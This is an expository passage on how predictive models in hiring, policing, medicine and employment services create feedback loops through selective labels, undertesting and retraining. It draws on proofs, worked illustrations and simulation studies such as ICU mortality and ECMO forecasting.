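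In a hypothetical example, two equally able groups, A and B, apply for jobs, and their files differ only in group membership. In interviews, recruiters can see a quality that the files don't record. It is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups and equals later job performance. The recruiters hire members of A who score above 4 and members of B who score above 6. Hired As therefore average 7 and hired Bs average 8, so a model trained on their performance favours B, the group that faced the higher bar. A model trained to predict who was hired favours A, because recruiters hired 60% of As and 40% of Bs. A developer might also keep all applicants in the data and record rejected applicants' performance as zero, in which case the model again favours A.

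| Label | Cases in the training data | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | Hired applicants | 7 | 8 | B |
| "Was hired" | All applicants | 60% | 40% | A |
| Job performance, zero if rejected | All applicants | 4.2 | 3.2 | A |

If the recruiters raise B's bar to 8, the predictions for B become 9, 20% and 1.8, so the performance model favours B more strongly and the other two favour A more strongly. None of these models is right about the applicants, who average 5 in both groups. With the original bars, the performance model overrates As by 2 points and Bs by 3, and raising B's bar to 8 increases the error for Bs to 4. Rambachan and Roth therefore separate accuracy from favourability, because more discrimination against a group makes the performance model's prediction for that group less accurate, but the error is in the group's favour.

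Their proof is short. Let μ be the average performance of all applicants from a group with a given file, and let *U* be how far the recruiter's fuller assessment of a person departs from μ. The recruiter hires anyone whose assessed performance reaches the common bar *c* plus an extra demand τ on the disadvantaged group. The average performance of those hired is then

$$\mu + \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid U \ge c+\tau-\mu\,].$$

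Raising τ removes the lowest remaining values of *U*, so the average of the rest cannot fall. In the illustration, μ is 5 and *U* ranges from −5 to 5. The cut-off is −1 for A and 1 for B, and the average of *U* above the cut-off is 2 for A and 3 for B.

Rambachan and Roth developed the argument for police searches, where biased officers search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion. Those searches find contraband less often, so a model trained on the results rates Black pedestrians as less risky. The same reversal occurs in hiring, even though discrimination there reduces the number of labels for the group instead of increasing it.

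### What the reversal depends on

A higher bar pushes the prediction up only if the hirer knows something useful that the data lack. Otherwise, the bar changes which files appear among the hired, but not how well people with the same file perform on average. The effect also requires the developer to train only on the selected cases and to predict their outcome. The model inherits the bias if the developer instead trains it to predict the hiring decision, or fills in zeros for rejected applicants.

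The reversal also depends on the form of the discrimination. Rambachan and Roth assume that the hirer judges everyone accurately but demands more of one group. They prove that the reversal still occurs when the hirer makes random errors unrelated to ability, under a mild condition on how those errors are distributed. But they acknowledge that stereotypes, or noisier judgements of one group, may lead to different conclusions. In the illustration, suppose recruiters cannot tell good Bs from bad ones and hire 40% of them at random. Hired Bs then average 5 and hired As still average 7, so the performance model favours A.

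Finally, the outcome has to be measured without bias. In the illustration, group B's advantage would disappear if supervisors marked everyone in B down by 1 point, and a 2-point penalty would turn it into a 1-point advantage for A. Unbiased measurement is probably the weakest assumption in hiring, because performance ratings are also human judgements, sometimes made by the same managers who chose the staff.

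The law may forbid an employer to give a model the applicant's group. If the rest of the file fully reveals the group, the ban makes no difference. If the file only partly reveals it, the predictions can shift in favour of either group. Suppose the higher bar mainly excludes Bs whose files resemble those of As. The few such Bs who are still hired perform better than those hired before, so the model predicts better performance for everyone with that kind of file, most of whom are As.

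Rambachan and Roth tested their predictions on records of over 350,000 searches from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They used only stops that had led to a search, so they knew whether each person carried contraband. They first used a model to estimate each person's risk from the recorded details and the officer's stated reason for the stop. They then removed the results of low-risk searches, as if those searches had never happened, but always kept the results of half the searches. To imitate biased officers, they applied a lower cut-off to Black pedestrians. They trained new models on the remaining data, without the stated reason. As the simulated bias grew, the model that predicted contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while the models that predicted the search, or counted people treated as unsearched as carrying nothing, placed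 more there.

The simulation confirms that the mechanism works with realistic files and a finite amount of data. It cannot show how often real discrimination takes the required form, because the researchers built that form into the data.

Employers who seek profit will not necessarily choose the model that reverses human prejudice. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares that model with one that passes the prejudice on, in a theoretical firm that hires from a disadvantaged group. If the human prejudice is strong enough, the firm does better on average over time with the model that passes it on.

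### Tests that nobody ordered

Developers of medical models often count a missing test result as negative, because a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction who get tested. Many models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, define the condition partly by laboratory tests, so an untested patient counts as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes the loop this could create. If doctors test one group less than equally sick patients from another, that group's missed cases are recorded as healthy. A model trained on those records underestimates the group's risk, and doctors who follow it test the group even less.

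Chang and colleagues studied how undertesting affects a model trained on the resulting records, using simulated patients whose true condition they knew. They measured how often the model ranked a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. When doctors undertested the group at higher risk, this measure differed between the groups, and the gap widened as more cases went unrecorded. When doctors undertested the group at lower risk, the gap stayed at or below 0.01 even if they missed nearly all of its cases, because there were few to miss. No gap is expected if the groups have the same features and the same link between features and disease, because the model then cannot tell the groups apart and underestimates risk equally for both, even though only one was undertested.

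Real testing rates differ by race, though not always in the same direction. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White emergency patients at two American hospitals, matched on age, sex, complaint and triage level. At the Boston hospital, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had blood cultures, which detect serious infections. For troponin, a blood test for heart damage, the rates were 17.2% and 19.3%. The differences were similar at the Michigan hospital. If developers count untested patients as negative, a model of infection and a model of heart damage could be biased in opposite directions. The records don't show why doctors ordered each test, so the differences alone do not establish that either group received too few tests.

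Training only on tested patients avoids the false negatives but brings back the problem of hidden information. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits and trained a model on the results of tests for heart attack. For some patients they also had electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity that were available to doctors but not included in the model's data. Adding these recordings lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of those patients, including all the untested patients whom the original model had placed at highest risk, which suggests that doctors had good reasons for skipping some tests.

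Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to the high-risk untested patients over the next 30 days instead of guessing the missing results. These patients had serious heart problems at rates above those at which clinical guidelines recommend testing, and a third of these problems led to death. So the doctors had overlooked many patients in real danger, even though the model overestimated their risk. A hospital can check this because it can record later illness and death whether or not it ordered the test. An employer rarely has comparable records for applicants it turned away.

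### Retraining on accepted cases alone

Rambachan and Roth analyse a single round of training, whereas *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies repeated retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, but their theorem assumes that every case has a label. In Valdrighi and colleagues' setting, the model accepts everyone whose score reaches a cut-off, and only accepted people receive labels. No recruiter with private impressions takes part, so two people with identical files are equally likely to succeed, whatever the decision. The difficulty is that some kinds of file never receive a label.

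They prove that a single retraining on accepted cases can land as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows, even if the population never changes. Their example has one feature, *x*, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the rest. Everyone would succeed if accepted. The model has a single setting θ, which can lie anywhere from 0 to some maximum *B*, and it predicts success with probability

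$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta x}}.$$

It accepts applicants whose predicted probability is at least one half. With labels for everyone, the best setting is θ = 0, which gives every applicant a probability of exactly one half, so it accepts them all.

If the developer starts with any θ above 0, the model accepts only applicants with *x* = 1, all of whom succeed. A larger θ fits these successes better, so retraining moves θ straight to *B* and keeps it there. If *B* is 5, the model gives accepted applicants a 99.3% chance of success and rejected ones 0.7%, although all the rejected applicants, nine tenths of the total, would have succeeded. The average loss on accepted applicants is only 0.007, so the model looks accurate, but across all applicants it is 4.5, compared with 0.69 for θ = 0. The loss across all applicants grows with *B*, which can be any size, so it has no general limit.

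The example works partly because the model is very rigid. The model has no constant term, so it cannot predict that everyone succeeds, and any increase in its prediction for *x* = 1 lowers its prediction for *x* = −1. A more flexible model might avoid this problem, but the example still rules out a general guarantee that retraining on accepted cases will work.

### Assuming the worst about rejected applicants

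The remedy that Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeps rejected applicants in the training data without pretending to know how they would have done. For each of them, the developer supplies a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* on the probability of success. The model's expected loss rises or falls in a straight line with that probability, so it is worst at one of the two limits. Training uses a smoothed version of this worst case,

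$$\bar{\ell} = \ell_0 + \log\!\left(e^{l\Delta}+e^{u\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \ell_1-\ell_0,$$

where ℓ₁ is the loss if the applicant would succeed and ℓ₀ the loss if they would fail. Accepted applicants keep their actual labels. The method extends work in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), which exploits the fact that different decision-makers may treat the same person differently.

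Each retraining then produces a model within some distance κ of the one that complete labels would have produced. The bound on κ shrinks when the model rejects fewer people or when the limits are closer together. If retraining with complete labels would multiply the distance between models by η each round, with η below 1, the new method eventually stays within κ/(1 − η) of the stable point, which is 2κ when η = 0.5. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the models remain within this distance, but not that they stop changing.

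In the two-value example, if the developer knows nothing about the rejected applicants (*l* = 0 and *u* = 1), retraining with the formula gives θ ≈ 0.105 instead of *B*. This is close to the correct value of 0, but the small error puts the predicted probability for *x* = −1 at 47%, just under the cut-off, so the model still rejects nine tenths of the applicants. If the developer knows that at least one in eight of the rejected applicants would succeed, the formula gives θ = 0 and the model accepts everyone.

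To get useful limits, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that similar people have similar chances. A sensitivity constant *L* is the most that the probability of success can change per unit of difference between two files. Suppose accepted applicants with a certain file succeed 70% of the time and *L* is 0.15. A rejected applicant whose file is one unit away must then have a probability of success between 55% and 85%. As successive models accept different kinds of people, the developer can compare each rejected file with more known cases, and the limits tighten.

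But the developer cannot learn *L* from accepted cases alone, because two populations could match among the people the model accepts and differ completely among those it rejects. The developer also needs expert knowledge or labels from applicants accepted at random. The reasoning also fails if recruiters use private impressions, because hired people then no longer represent rejected people with similar files. For such decisions, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial answers unless the analyst adds further assumptions.

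### The lending test

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated loan market based on American credit-score data. In each of 400 rounds, a model scored 100,000 applicants and accepted those with at least a 50% predicted chance of repaying. Credit scores rose for applicants who were likely to repay, especially if the model rated them highly, and fell for those who were unlikely to repay. Training also penalised differences between the average scores of Black and White applicants. The researchers compared each method with a model that received every applicant's label.

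The worst-case method came closest to the stable point of that fully informed model. Its limits on rejected applicants' repayment probability narrowed to about 16% and 24%, an average gap of 8 percentage points. Training only on accepted applicants ended farther from the stable point, and adding data from earlier rounds made almost no difference because those rounds had left out much the same people. A standard correction that gives more weight to applicants who were unlikely to be accepted failed completely, because it requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of acceptance and a fixed cut-off gives some of them none.

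These runs assumed that the developer knew the true *L*, 0.15. Setting it 50% too high increased the distance from the stable point from 0.212 to 0.282 but left the average loss at 0.336. Setting it 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.159, but the limits may then exclude the truth for some applicants, and the guarantee no longer holds. In a more realistic run, the researchers estimated *L* from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants and got 0.287, nearly twice the true value. The loss rose by only 0.001, and the distance grew to 0.363, which was still smaller than for the competing methods.

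The worst-case method's practical advantage is less clear than its advantage in distance from the stable point. A rival method in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) fills in missing labels with the model's own estimates. When credit scores responded more strongly to the model, this rival performed as well as the fully informed model, even though it ended farther from the stable point. The market also suited the worst-case method, because repayment depended smoothly on a credit score and group membership, and no loan officer acted on private information. Job applications are much harder to place on a scale where applicants with similar positions would perform similarly.

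### Which label, and who is missing from it

Suppose that, in the illustration with groups A and B, recruiters still interview everyone, keep A's bar at 4 and would set B's at 6 without a model. They lower B's bar from 6 by one point for every point the model rates Bs above As, and the employer retrains the model only on its latest hires. The first model rates Bs 1 point higher, so their bar falls to 5. Hired Bs now average 7.5, so the next model rates Bs only half a point higher and their bar rises to 5.5. It then falls to 5.25 and eventually settles at about 5.33. The loop removes a third of the original difference between the bars. It cannot remove all of it, because the model's preference for Bs comes from the discrimination and weakens as the discrimination declines.

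If the label is "was hired", the same recruiters can end up much further from equal treatment. Suppose they set the bar for Bs at 6, plus half a point for every 10 percentage points by which the model rates Bs below As. The bar rises from 6 to 7, 7.5 and 7.75, approaching 8, where the employer hires 60% of As and 20% of Bs.

Training on the performance label can bring the bars for As and Bs closer together only while the employer keeps hiring some Bs. If it hires none, the model's predictions for Bs depend on how it extrapolates from As, and retraining on more As cannot correct those predictions if they are wrong. The employer would have to hire some Bs regardless of their scores to find out whether the predictions are accurate.

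## When the decision changes the outcome: medical proofs and simulations

A hospital's records of illness and death have fewer gaps than an employer's records of job performance. But they show only what happened under the treatment each patient received, not whether a patient who died would have survived with different care. Doctors may have chosen the treatment a patient received because of a model's forecast. If so, the next model trained on these records learns partly from the first model's effect on treatment, even when every record is accurate.

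When doctors act on a model's forecast, they can change the outcome, which can make the model look better or worse than it is. It can look better if a forecast of death leads doctors to withhold treatment, or worse if a warning leads them to treat in time. Bias in this section mostly means systematic error in a model's forecasts. The evidence comes from proofs and simulations of how a forecast affects treatment and then the outcome, and sometimes how the outcome affects retraining, but the researchers had to assume how closely doctors follow the model.

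### Forecasts that remove the evidence against them

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical patient with a predicted survival of 9%, just under the 10% cut-off for ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood. In this scenario, from 2020 to 2025 doctors apply the cut-off to everyone with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant, and the developers then retrain the model on data from those years. The model's forecast for the group falls from 9% to 0%, which puts these patients even further from qualifying for ECMO.

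The forecast falls to exactly 0% only if nobody in the group survives without the machine. If 3% did, it would fall to 3%, with the same consequence. The loop depends on a strict cut-off and on a treatment that would have saved some of these patients. Suppose the true survival rate with ECMO was 11% and the first forecast was 2 points too low. If doctors had kept treating the group, the hospital's later records would have allowed it to correct the error. Under the cut-off, it has no such records. It would also not notice if ECMO improved enough to save a fifth of these patients.

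Doctors face a real problem of this kind with patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes how doctors use tests of brain damage to predict whether such a patient will recover. If the tests point to a poor outcome, the doctors and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Withdrawal of life support is the main cause of death in these patients after the first 24 hours.

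Mertens and colleagues call the prediction a transformative prophecy if the patient would otherwise have recovered, and an operative one if the outcome would have been poor anyway. The patient's file looks the same in both cases, a bad test result followed by death, so hospitals can't tell from it whether the test was right. After a good test result, treatment continues, so hospitals can learn from the error if the patient then does badly.

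The hidden errors can pass into new tests. One established test, which measures the brain's response to nerve stimulation, has an estimated false positive rate of 7.7%. Among 100 patients who would recover if treatment continued, it would wrongly mark about 8 as hopeless, and those 8 would die after doctors withdrew life support. If researchers then used the patients' records to evaluate a new test that had correctly predicted recovery for all 100, they would count 8 errors, while a test that repeated the old mistakes would get a perfect score. This happens even if the treating doctors never see the new test's results. They may often see them, since only 9 of 73 studies in a review cited by Mertens and colleagues reported keeping the results from the treating doctors.

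Continuing treatment for everyone would expose the errors, but it would also keep some patients alive in a condition that they and their families wanted to avoid. Mertens and colleagues say this arguably harms those patients.

### A better score and worse survival

Medical researchers often judge a forecasting model by its AUC, or "area under the curve". For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the probability that it gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Researchers call this ability to tell patients apart "discrimination", which here does not mean unfair treatment.

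*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* calls a model harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse after doctors start using the model than before, and self-fulfilling if the model's AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. A model can meet both definitions.

A hypothetical hospital treats all its patients with some disease, half of them younger and half older. Survival is 60% among the younger patients and 50% among the older ones, and a model forecasts these rates correctly. To save resources, the hospital then treats only patients whose forecast is above 55%, and the older patients' survival falls to 30%. Average survival drops from 55% to 45%, while the model's AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.65.

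For two equal groups with survival rates *a* and *b*, where the model ranks the first group higher,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac12 + \frac{a-b}{2(a+b)(2-a-b)}.$$

The gap in survival grows from 10 points to 30, and the denominator happens to stay the same, so the AUC's distance from 0.5 triples. The model has not changed, but it separates survivors from non-survivors better because the hospital has widened the survival gap between the two groups of patients.

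The paper's theorem covers patients who differ in one yes-or-no feature. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose model forecast is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same, and each group includes some people with the predicted outcome and some without it. Under these conditions, if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, the AUC cannot fall.

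If a hospital that used to treat everyone withdraws an effective treatment from the patients with the worse forecast, their survival falls. If a hospital that used to treat no one starts giving the treatment to the patients with the better forecast, their survival rises. The survival gap between the two groups widens in both cases, although the first hospital has harmed patients and the second has helped them. This result does not depend on how well the model discriminated in the old data, so even an excellent validation study before deployment does not protect against harm.

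Anyone who knows the earlier treatment policy can work backwards from a change in the AUC to its cause, as long as the theorem's conditions hold:

| What the model predicts, and whom doctors now treat | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises, using the model was | If the AUC falls, using the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival; they treat patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
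| The same | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack; they treat patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| The same | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table's results hold because treatment changes for only one group, so any change in the AUC must come from that group. For the same reason, a model that harms one group also lowers the average outcome. When a treatment helps one group and harms the other, the theorem no longer guarantees whether the AUC will rise or fall, but harmful self-fulfilling models still occur. In the paper's numerical experiments, these models appeared with treatment effects of ordinary size, and the AUC could rise by more than 0.1.

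In the paper's main example, a medical centre causes this kind of harm while trying to spare people with end-stage cancer the side effects of palliative radiotherapy. It limits the treatment to those with the longest expected survival, which a model predicts from how fast the tumour grows. The predictions are correct, since people with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but those tumours also respond better to radiation. Because the centre uses expected survival as a stand-in for expected benefit, it stops treating the patients who would have benefited and continues to treat those who do not. Doctors already use forecasts in a similar way for small cell lung cancer, where prognostic scores are meant to spare patients with poor prospects a treatment that seems futile, though that alone is no evidence of harm.

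### Calibration before and after

Calibration is a stricter test than the AUC because it requires events to happen as often as the model forecasts. In the illustration, the model passes this test on the old records but fails it after deployment. It still gives older patients a 50% chance of survival, but only 30% survive.

The paper proves that a model calibrated on the old data remains calibrated after deployment only if, for every group, either the treatment has stayed the same or the change in treatment makes no difference to the group's average outcome. The model's forecast for a group is the same before and after deployment, so if it is right both times, the group's average outcome must also be the same. A model that is well calibrated in both periods has therefore not improved the average outcome of any group, though a hospital may take the calibration as a sign of success. If the purpose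 was to save lives, a better sign would be that fewer patients die after deployment than the model forecasts.

Poor calibration alone does not show what went wrong, since the hospital may be seeing sicker patients. Retraining, the usual repair, also removes this warning sign. If the hospital in the illustration retrains its model on current records, the new forecasts are 60% for younger patients and 30% for older ones. These forecasts match the outcomes, and the AUC is 0.65. As long as the older patients stay untreated, further retraining returns the same model, which makes it a stable point. Its performance figures do not show that half of the older patients used to survive.

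Real treatment policies are more complicated than the theorem assumes. Doctors usually treat some patients in every group, they weigh many features at once, and they may depart from the threshold. The AUC can then change for several reasons, so the table is no longer reliable. The paper presents the table as a way to check for harm after a hospital has deployed a model without a proper trial.

### Models that look wrong because their warnings worked

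Besides its ECMO case, *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes one in which the model is a "victim of its own success". The model warns that a patient with sepsis on an ordinary ward will probably develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone at once, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. The record then contains a high predicted risk and no event, just as it would after a false alarm.

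Suppose that, without extra treatment, blood pressure would collapse in 10% of moderately ill patients and 30% of severely ill ones, and that the two groups are equally large. The model forecasts both rates correctly. Doctors treat everyone with a forecast above 20%, which halves the risk for severely ill patients to 15%. The overall rate of collapse falls from 20% to 12.5%, but the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56, and the forecast for severely ill patients is now double the observed rate. If treatment instead cut their risk to 5%, the AUC would be 0.41, worse than chance, because the patients with the highest forecasts would have the fewest collapses. As *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* points out, the models that prompt the most successful treatment may appear the least accurate, and hospitals may therefore stop using them.

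Retraining can do more damage than abandoning the model. In the illustration where treatment halves the risk, a model trained on the new records forecasts risks of 10% and 15%. Both are below 20%, so doctors stop giving the extra treatment and the risk of severely ill patients returns to 30%. The next model, trained on that period, flags them again. The hospital then alternates between giving these patients the extra treatment and withholding it, much like the forecast described by Perdomo and colleagues that switches between 1 and 0. Pooling the records of all periods does not solve the problem, because the forecast for severely ill patients then hovers around 20% and they get the extra treatment in only about two periods out of three.

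Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse the general case. Once a risk score is part of routine care, it becomes one of the causes of the outcome. If developers fit a new score to the resulting data and replace the old score with it, the new one is miscalibrated because the old one no longer influences outcomes. Liley and colleagues call this "naive updating" and show that when developers do it repeatedly, performance can get worse even if their fitting methods improve. In their illustration, the second model fits its data perfectly, but its predictions would be right only if severely ill patients kept receiving a treatment that the old score alone had triggered.

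### Simulations in which false alarms come true

Several research groups have simulated this kind of retraining with real patients' records. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used 31,269 intensive care records from a Boston hospital, covering 1996 to 2019. About 10% of the patients had died. Their model predicted which patients would die, and simulated doctors who trusted a prediction of death moved the patient to palliative care. If that patient had actually survived, the researchers changed the record to a death, then retrained the model on the altered data. When the model missed a death, they left the record unchanged because they assumed the patient would have died even with treatment.

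At the start, the model gave false alarms for 20% of survivors. After every update, the researchers reset the cut-off to bring the rate back to 20% in the current data, but the false alarm rate kept climbing on unaltered test records. The AUC barely moved for logistic regression, a simple formula that gives each feature a weight.

A rough calculation shows how false alarms can rise while the AUC stays the same. Of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive with treatment. The first model raises false alarms for 180 of them, and they die without treatment, which leaves 720 recorded survivors. The second model's cut-off flags 20% of those 720, or 144, as well as the kinds of patients flagged before. It therefore raises false alarms for 324 of every 900 patients who could survive, or 36%. The next two models reach 49% and 59%. This assumes that each model learns the altered labels perfectly and that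 the developer uses only the latest records. The AUC stays the same because it depends only on the ranking of patients, which doesn't change as the cut-off moves down it.

The calculation also shows how extreme the assumption of complete trust is. Recorded deaths would rise from 100 to 280 per 1,000 patients in the first round, which a hospital would surely notice before it retrained the model. Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis. When they let doctors follow the model only 50% to 90% of the time, the false alarm rate rose more slowly.

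Another version of the simulation made the doctors' trust fall as the model's false alarm rate rose. This slowed the feedback loop with one type of model but not with another, a random forest. The doctors' trust depended on the false alarm rate in the original training records. For the random forest that rate went down, so the doctors trusted it more while it raised more and more false alarms about new patients.

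In this simulation, updating a random forest with clean records improved its performance, but updating it with altered records made it perform worse than if it had never been updated. Refitting a model to the past year alone was one of the worst options, although earlier research on data from the same hospital had recommended it as the quickest way to adapt to changes.

Two years later, the same group studied what speeds up the process in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022). They use "error amplification" for a loop in which a model's errors corrupt later labels until the model predicts its own earlier outputs. They mostly assumed full automation, so every false alarm became a recorded death, and they updated their models once a year.

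The choice of cut-off mattered a great deal. A common choice is the one that maximises the F1 score, which balances missed deaths against false alarms. In the Boston data, this produced false alarms for 19% of survivors. A cut-off that produced false alarms for 9% had a slightly lower F1 score at first, but after 2002 its model had the higher AUC on average. The type of model mattered too. With false alarms for 20% of survivors, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it was flexible enough to learn the wrong labels. With clean data, the network would eventually have been the better model.

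Doctors' scepticism helped more than the number of prevented errors would suggest. Adam and colleagues compared a model with a 20% false alarm rate, whose errors doctors caught half the time, with a model with a 10% rate, whose false alarms always ended in a recorded death. Both models' false alarms added about the same number of deaths to the first batch of new data, yet the first model deteriorated considerably less. A likely reason is that the simulated doctors caught errors at random, so the data still included some survivors from every kind of patient the model wrongly flagged. Real doctors would probably catch the obvious errors and miss the convincing ones, so the data would include fewer survivors to correct the convincing errors.

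In tests on a separate set of income data, frequent updates did no extra harm when the researchers kept all the earlier records, but did considerable harm when they used a moving window that dropped the oldest ones. Hardt's calculation for language models had favoured discarding old data, because independent information arrived in every round and the old batches preserved the model's past influence. Here the oldest records are the only ones the model had not influenced, so discarding them removes the best source of correction.

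### Simulations in which warnings prevent deaths

*Error Amplification* deliberately leaves out correct warnings that save patients. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) focus on these warnings in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, and criticise earlier work on feedback loops for assuming unrealistic neglect and rigid obedience to wrong predictions. They divided the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston into ten periods, trained a model on one period and simulated its use in the next. They assumed that doctors acted on a chosen share of the model's correct warnings, called the effective intervention rate, and prevented those deaths, so they changed those patients' records to show survival. They then retrained the model and set its cut-off to catch 90% of deaths.

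The main measure of damage was specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. In the Boston data, even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, a single retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, which means the share of survivors with a false alarm rose from 56% to 73%. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance largely levelled off after one or two retrainings, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk. The later journal version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, reports a 9% to 39% loss of specificity after one retraining.

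These losses are surprisingly large for such a small intervention. If warnings prevent 5% of deaths among flagged patients, whatever their risk, a patient with a 12% risk of death appears to have an 11.4% risk, which hardly changes the order in which a model ranks patients. The losses also grew slowly as the warnings became more effective. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity fell by 20% when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death and by 31% when half did.

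Part of this may be due to a second assumption by Vaid and colleagues, that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly classified as safe died because staff gave them less attention. If about a tenth of patients die, as in Adam and colleagues' records from the same database, the 5% setting removes four or five deaths per 1,000 patients, and the neglect adds about as many. The added deaths occur among people who look healthy, so a model that must catch 90% of all deaths has to flag many more patients, which lowers its specificity. The results for the lowest setting may therefore reflect the assumed neglect as much as successful warnings.

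One model can also spoil the data for another. In New York, Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function. Of the 1,074 deaths in the records for a later mortality model, 404 had followed such an injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings were effective, 185 of these deaths disappeared from the data, and the mortality model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. A developer who checked only for the influence of earlier mortality models would have missed this.

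Two models used at the same time can interfere with each other even without retraining. Vaid and colleagues assumed that acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition and so invalidates the other's. When doctors acted on 10% of correct predictions, this affected 259 of the two models' predictions, and at 75% it affected 12,803. The assumption is strong, since many treatments would leave the other prediction roughly right.

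### An estimate from a hospital ward

The effective intervention rate is the most important unknown in these simulations. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate it for CHARTwatch, a tool that predicts which patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. The hospital has used it since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, they surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Whether they agreed was associated with what they did next. An alert that only confirms what a doctor already expects probably changes little, so the number of alerts is a poor measure of how much the tool alters outcomes.

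The researchers then simulated retraining with a range of values. The simulation closest to their observations assumed that 10% of correct alerts prevented deterioration. For CHARTwatch, the AUC changed by less than 2% at each retraining, but the losses added up. If each retraining lowered the AUC by one point, five of them would take a model from 0.80 to 0.75. The effect per round was much smaller than Vaid and colleagues found with half the intervention rate, and this estimate is probably the better guide to a ward like this one. However, it is based on only 100 alerts in one hospital, and the retraining was simulated.

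A model can also perform worse if it is never retrained. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* took a model trained on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on visits from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. The model ran only in simulation, so its forecasts could not have altered the records. The benefit of this clean retraining, about 2%, is roughly as large as the upper limit of the damage that Colacci and colleagues estimate for one contaminated retraining. The two studies predict different events in different hospitals, but the comparison suggests that a fixed rule either for or against retraining is unsafe. Hospitals have little research to go on, since academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining, according to *Considering the missing science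 of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*.

### Help that changes a job seeker's prospects

An employment service also changes the outcomes it predicts, because its training courses can make people more employable. In *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*, Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2023) simulated such a service, inspired by a system in Austria. They define bias as a difference between groups and include continual retraining in the feedback loop.

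Each simulated person belongs to one of two equally sized groups, privileged or underprivileged, and has two skills, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are averaged to give total skill. The first skill has the same distribution in both groups. The second is higher on average in the privileged group, but the two groups' distributions overlap widely. Employers see both skills, and the chance of getting a job rises with total skill. In some runs, employers also favour privileged applicants who are no more skilled than others.

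The employment service sees only *x*₁. It uses the records of people who have already found work to predict whether a job seeker will take a long time to find a job. Scher and colleagues compared a base model that uses only *x*₁ with a full model that also uses group membership. Group membership is informative because it is related to the skill that the service cannot see.

People with good prospects get one round of help and return to the labour market immediately. People with poor prospects leave the market for five time steps and receive six rounds. Each round raises a skill according to

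$$x_{\text{next}} = x + k\,(x_{\max} - x),$$

where *k* is 0.002 at full strength, so one round closes 0.2% of the distance to the highest possible skill and six rounds close about 1.2%. The researchers tested four policies:

- The same strength of help for everyone.
- Help only for people with poor predicted prospects.
- Help only for people with good predicted prospects.
- The same strength for everyone, except that help is half as effective for people with good prospects whom the model wrongly places in the lower category.

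With the base model and unprejudiced employers, the gap in average skill between the groups hardly changed under any policy. This makes sense because *x*₁ contains no information about the group at the start, so the service treats the two groups much alike. With the full model, the gap shrank under all four policies but never closed. It shrank least when only people with good prospects received help. The other three policies reduced the gap more when employers were prejudiced, and their results were similar, so targeting in itself made little difference.

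That last finding depends on how Scher and colleagues define untargeted help. Even under the first policy, people with poor predicted prospects get six rounds of help and the others get one. The full model gives more people in the underprivileged group a poor forecast, so the group receives more training. Here a poor forecast helps people build skill, whereas for the ECMO patients it meant losing treatment. The same kind of model can therefore narrow or widen a gap, depending on how the institution responds to a poor forecast.

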